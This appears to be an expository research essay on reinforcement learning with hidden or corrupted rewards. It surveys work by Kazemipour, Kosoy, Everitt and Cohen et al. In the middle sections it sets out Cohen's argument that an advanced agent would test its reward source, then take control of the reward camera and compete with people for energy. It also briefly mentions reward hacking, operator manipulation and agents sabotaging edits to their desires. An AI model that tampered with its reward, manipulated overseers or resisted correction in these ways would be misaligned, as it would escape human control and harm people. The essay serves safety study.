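*Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that do not always see their reward. A monitor, such as a supervisor or a measuring instrument, shows the agent either its true reward or nothing. If the supervisor goes home, the task and its rewards stay the same, but the agent no longer sees the rewards.

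An agent can observe some hidden rewards only by giving up other reward. In an example from *Beyond Optimism* (2024), an agent loses reward on every step until it picks up a coin, and it can see what coins are worth only after pressing a button. An agent that assumes the best about unseen rewards takes the small coin, because it is closer and might be worth as much as the large one. To learn that the large coin is worth more, the agent has to take extra steps to press the button, losing reward on each one.

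Other rewards are never observed. Kazemipour and colleagues describe an agent that can go right to a snake, up to some gold bars, or left to either a snake or a treasure chest. It never sees the result of going left. Suppose the snake is worth −1, the gold 0.5 and the treasure 1. An agent that plans for the worst case takes the gold, while one that maximizes expected reward goes left if it is more than 75% sure of the treasure. Unlike the robot at the door, neither agent ever finds out whether it chose well, so it can repeat a wrong choice and lose reward on every attempt.

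Kazemipour and colleagues apply the pessimistic rule to every environment that differs from the real one only in rewards the monitor never shows. At first, an agent cannot tell whether a reward is permanently hidden or just hard to see. Assuming the worst from the start would discourage it from looking, but if it stayed optimistic it would keep looking forever for rewards it can never see. Their algorithm therefore sets aside some time just to look for hidden rewards, then assumes the worst about those it still hasn't seen. If each attempt had a 5% chance of revealing a visible reward, the chance of missing it 90 times in a row would be about 1%.

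### Two hypotheses and one observation

Kosoy (2019), in *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards*, gives a minimal case in which no learner can do well. The agent has two actions, A and B, and always receives the same observation. Under one hypothesis, A leads to a state worth 1 and B to a state worth 0. Under the other, the results are swapped. None of the agent's actions are irreversible, but it can't learn which hypothesis is true because its observation never changes.

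Suppose the agent takes action A a share p of the time. Its average reward per step is then p under one hypothesis and 1 − p under the other. These add up to 1, so under at least one hypothesis the agent averages 0.5 or less per step, while an agent that knew the truth would earn 1. Under that hypothesis, the agent's total shortfall, called regret, grows by an average of at least 0.5 per step for as long as it runs.

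A belief-based reward replaces the hidden reward with its expected value, which hides the shortfall without removing it. With even odds, both actions have an expected reward of 0.5, so the agent appears to do as well as possible even if it always takes the worthless action.

Giving an agent an action that reveals missing information can reduce its regret, even if the action itself incurs a loss. In *Cleaning up the neighborhood*, Lattimore and Szepesvári (2018) consider a spam filter that loses 1 for each wrong guess and is never told which guesses were wrong. Its regret can grow in proportion to the number of messages, n. They then add a third action, "don't know", which incurs a loss of c and reveals whether the message was spam. The best achievable regret then grows roughly as √n if c is above 0 and at most 0.5, and as n^(2/3) if c is higher. Over a million messages, ignoring constant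 factors, that is a regret of 1,000 or 10,000 instead of a million.

Kosoy distinguishes rewards that an agent does not perceive from rewards that nothing could reveal. Someone in Dominica who donates to prevent malaria in Africa may never see the result, but other people could measure it. By contrast, no measurement could detect a being whose existence made no difference to anything observable.

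To exclude the second kind of reward, Kosoy treats two states as the same if every course of action would produce the same observations with the same probabilities from both. Rewards may depend only on states defined in this way. Kosoy proves that, for every such reward function that varies smoothly enough, some experiment gives an estimate of the reward in its starting state that is correct on average.

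The experiment can interfere with the agent's task. Suppose an agent uses levers to make paperclips inside a closed box. Opening a shutter shows the paperclips but makes the machinery ruin them, so the agent has to keep the shutter closed most of the time. A reward can also be hidden even when the agent can see the state. A robot that sorts gold and silver balls by weight can see which ball is which, but it has to weigh some to find out which metal is heavier.

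Excluding unobservable rewards is a problem for a bodyguard robot that might have to block a bullet with its own body. If the robot receives the same blank observation forever after its destruction, Kosoy's definition gives it the same reward whether or not the person it was protecting survives. In a reply quoted in *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety*, Kosoy still considers it important to understand how agents could value quantities they cannot observe.

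### When any reward reading may be false

Kazemipour and colleagues assume that the monitor never lies. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, drop that assumption. The agent sees only

observed reward in state s = C_s(true reward in s)

where the corruption function C_s can turn any reward into any other. One of their examples is a house robot whose reward sensor short-circuits in the shower and reports the maximum.

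Suppose the robot reads 1 in the shower and 0.8 when it bakes cakes. These readings fit both of the following accounts:

| | True reward in the shower | True reward for baking |
|---|---|---|
| The shower reading is false | 0 | 0.8 |
| The baking reading is false | 1 | 0.2 |

The true rewards in each column add up to 1, so whatever the robot does, its average rewards under the two accounts add up to 1. If it always bakes, it forgoes 0.8 reward per step if the baking reading is false, and the same holds for always showering if the shower reading is false. If it divides its time equally, it forgoes 0.4 under either account, which is the smallest loss it can guarantee.

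The general theorem uses the same mirror image. For any true reward function R, 1 − R fits the same readings if the corruption function changes to match. Everitt and colleagues conclude that every policy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst policy. The theorem assumes that every reward function and every corruption function is possible, so the readings need not depend on the true reward.

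Milder assumptions don't necessarily help. Suppose at most two of ten states are corrupt, and the agent can reach any state and stay there. The reward readings are 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, and the agent settles in the state that reads 1. Another environment could give the same readings even though that state's true reward is 0.1 and the state that reads 0.1 has a true reward of 1. In that environment, the agent loses 0.9 per step. Everitt and colleagues show that this can happen even to an agent that treats readings only as evidence and tries to maximise the true reward. This is a worst case, and an agent could expect to do better if it had good reason to consider such swaps rare, but that reason would have to come from something other than the readings.

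### Feedback about one state from another

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a robot can learn the value of being in the shower only from the sensor reading it gets there. Everitt and colleagues call feedback decoupled when the agent can also learn about a state while in another state. Such feedback might come from an expert's choices, stories about what people value, or a person's careful evaluation of a described situation.

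Their example has two rooms, each worth 0 or 1, and the readings are corrupt in at most one of them. The table lists the reward for room 1 first, then room 2, with a dash for a reward the agent can't see.

| Feedback | Reading in room 1 | Reading in room 2 | Possible true rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0, – | –, 1 | (0, 0), (0, 1) or (1, 1) |
| Decoupled | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | (0, 1) |

With decoupled feedback, any other answer would mean that both rooms gave false readings. If up to q states are corrupt, the agent can learn a state's true reward when it can observe that reward from a state known to be safe or from more than 2q states. In the second case, most of the readings must be correct, so the agent can take a majority vote. Everitt and colleagues prove that if this holds for every state, and the agent can always get from any state to any other, then the average regret per step of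 an agent that seeks true reward falls to zero.

The escape depends on the limit q. If corruption affected every state consistently, all the readings would agree and all would be wrong. The limit can easily fail, as it does with the taped camera. The tape goes wherever the robot goes, so each of N locations gives two states, one with tape and one without. N states are then corrupt, and the vote needs more than 2N states when only 2N exist. The robot would need a safe state, such as a workshop where an engineer checks the lens before every reading. Everitt and colleagues also say their assumption fits faulty sensors better than human judges who make systematic mistakes.

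### The box and the camera

An agent can often test what determines its reward signal, even if it can't test whether the signal is right. In *Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward* (2022), Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne argue that a very capable agent would run such a test and then take control of the signal. Cohen explains the argument in the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*.

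Imagine a magic box that displays a number between 0 and 1 for how good the world is. A camera reads the number, and a computer passes it to the agent as reward. The agent's history fits two models equally well. In the box model, reward equals the number on the box. In the camera model, it equals the number the camera sees. The argument has six premises:

1. A sufficiently advanced agent forms hypotheses about where its reward comes from, at least as well as a person would.
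2. It plans rationally under uncertainty and understands the value of information.
3. It has no strong initial bias towards the box model.
4. Testing the two models against each other costs little.
5. Some course of action would let the agent secure its reward signal permanently, even against human opposition.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent can beat less capable opponents if winning is possible.

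Given the first four premises, the agent would test the box model. It could hold a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. Its reward would match the number on the paper, which would refute the box model. The agent's best plan would then be to keep the camera reading 1. In The Decoder, Cohen and Hutter add that more energy could always reduce the risk of damage to the camera, so the agent would compete with people for all the energy they need to survive.

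The agent correctly learns from the test that its reward follows the camera. The test gives no evidence of what the designers wanted, because the readings would be the same if they had wanted the agent to look at paper.

How attractive the test is depends on how far ahead the agent looks. Suppose honest work earns 0.6 per step, the test costs one step's reward, and control of the camera would then earn 1 per step at no further cost. If N steps remain after the test, and the agent gives the camera model probability p, the test is worthwhile when

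p × 0.4 × N > 0.6,  or  p > 1.5/N

With five steps left, p has to exceed 30%. With 1,000 steps left, 0.15% is enough.

### Objections to the premises

Alex Turner questions whether agents would think about reward at all. In a later note on *Against rewards over observations*, Turner says that reward shapes an AI's circuits during training and that treating reward as specifying a goal is a misconception. Cohen replies that some agents must learn what counts as success as they go. An agent that plays one unfamiliar video game after another has to treat some observation, such as the score, as evidence of what it should be doing. It could then interfere with that observation. The reply is convincing for agents that keep learning new tasks, but Cohen accepts that a policy for one narrow task may do well without reasoning this way.

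People are a possible counterexample, since evolution selected them for leaving descendants, but few make that their aim. Cohen answers that evolution is slow and learns only from real lives. A training algorithm with a world model could also test policies on situations that have never occurred. This difference weakens the analogy, but it doesn't show what such training would produce.

An agent can also be designed to violate the premise about rational testing. Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent, for example, violates it by leaving the keyboard alone.

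The assumption that the agent is not biased towards the box model may not hold in some settings. Cohen thinks that, for a chess program, "reward comes from winning" would be far simpler than a theory about a computer on planet Earth that someone could tamper with. If a simplicity prior halves a model's probability for each extra bit of description, 30 extra bits divide it by about a billion. In the example above, the test would then be worthwhile only if more than about 1.5 billion steps remained. But an agent that already has to understand cameras and computers needs few extra bits to represent the camera model.

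One of the podcast's hosts suggested showing the agent examples of paper in front of the camera and telling it that those readings don't count. Cohen replied that if someone cancels a reading by pressing a button, the camera model needs only one exception: reward is what the camera sees unless someone presses the button. Cohen would like researchers to investigate whether repeated additions like this could make the camera model so complicated that the agent ignores it.

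An agent that cares about only the next few steps gives up relatively more by running a test. *MONA* (2025) trains agents to look only a short way ahead and relies on an overseer's approval to account for longer-term effects. This prevented some multi-step reward hacking that ordinary training caused. Cohen warns that an agent that cares about only the next hour might still try to stop the clock that measures the hour.

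Whether the agent could take control depends partly on how it is engineered. Cohen suggests sealing the agent in a room with its operator and having it care only about rewards that arrive before the operator leaves. It might manipulate the operator, but it would have no reason to plan for events outside the room. The hosts asked whether rival agents would keep one another in check. Cohen expects them to cooperate, because they could all receive maximum reward at once. This argument is weaker if their goals conflict, although Cohen thinks a balance of power between such agents would be unstable. No theorem establishes that a takeover is possible, and Cohen agrees that it would be very hard.

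### What a planning agent wants

Byrnes disputes the inference that an agent that learns from reward will want reward. The agent in *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* plans for whatever it has learned to find desirable in its world model, such as a clean house or a good meal. When a reward differs from the agent's prediction, a simple learning process adjusts what the agent finds desirable. The reward signal is only one of the things in the world model that the agent might come to desire this way.

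Byrnes gives several reasons why the signal might gain little. Credit may go mainly to events slightly before the reward. Also, once one concept predicts the reward correctly, there is no error left to give value to another. In a simple version of such learning, the agent predicts

predicted reward = w_world × x_world + w_signal × x_signal

and adjusts the weights in proportion to the prediction error. Suppose x_world and x_signal are both 1 when things go well, and the agent has already learned w_world = 1. Its prediction is then correct, so w_signal stays at 0 even after the agent finds out that the signal exists.

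The protection lasts only while the signal matches x_world. If a sheet of paper happens to make the signal 1 when x_world is 0, the prediction is too low by 1 and w_signal starts to rise. Byrnes's argument therefore gives a reason why an agent might never seek out the test, but it is less reassuring about an agent that comes across the result by accident.

Byrnes expects the agent to have a weak desire for reward, which competes with its other desires, rather than a strong one that excludes everything else. The robot might or might not try to seize the remote control that delivers its reward. Its other desires are not necessarily safe either, because Byrnes expects the agent, by default, to sabotage the process that edits them.

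Cohen responds to Turner's similar objection that "the agent wants to win at chess" and "the agent is convinced that reward comes from winning at chess" describe the same behaviour, and that either description requires an enormous bias towards one explanation of past rewards. Byrnes's account suggests that some of this bias could come from the advantage held by whichever concept the agent learns first. How strong this advantage would be in a very capable agent is an empirical question that neither argument resolves.

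### New evidence and new assumptions

Both models would fit a longer recording of the box from the same camera equally well, and the members of an ensemble trained on that recording could agree on every prediction. To rank the two models as the designers would, the agent needs either evidence that doesn't come through the camera or a prior assumption, such as a limit on how many states are corrupt.

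A second instrument helps only if it does not fail together with the first. If two cameras each give a false reading 1% of the time, independently, both are wrong 0.01% of the time. But if one sheet of paper can cover both lenses, both could be wrong as much as 1% of the time, and comparing their readings would not reveal the error.

An agent could also learn from human behaviour, as in inverse reinforcement learning, where it watches what people do and infers what they are trying to achieve. But Hear This Idea's interview with Cohen points out that these observations also arrive through a machine. The same records fit a model in which people acted to bring about good results and a model in which they acted so that the machine would record human-like actions. An agent that adopted the second model might take over the machine to keep such records coming.

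A designer can instead assume that what a trusted person would do is safe, and keep the agent close to a learned model of that person. *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* shows that this constraint becomes unreliable for an advanced agent when the model is a Bayesian predictor. In the interview, Cohen explains how a related method can fail. In an unfamiliar situation, a good predictor can't rule out actions the person would never take, and might give each a one-in-a-million chance. If the agent may choose anything in the most rewarding trillionth of predicted behaviour, it can take those actions. Cohen has worked on an imitator that leaves this probability unassigned and asks the person for another demonstration.
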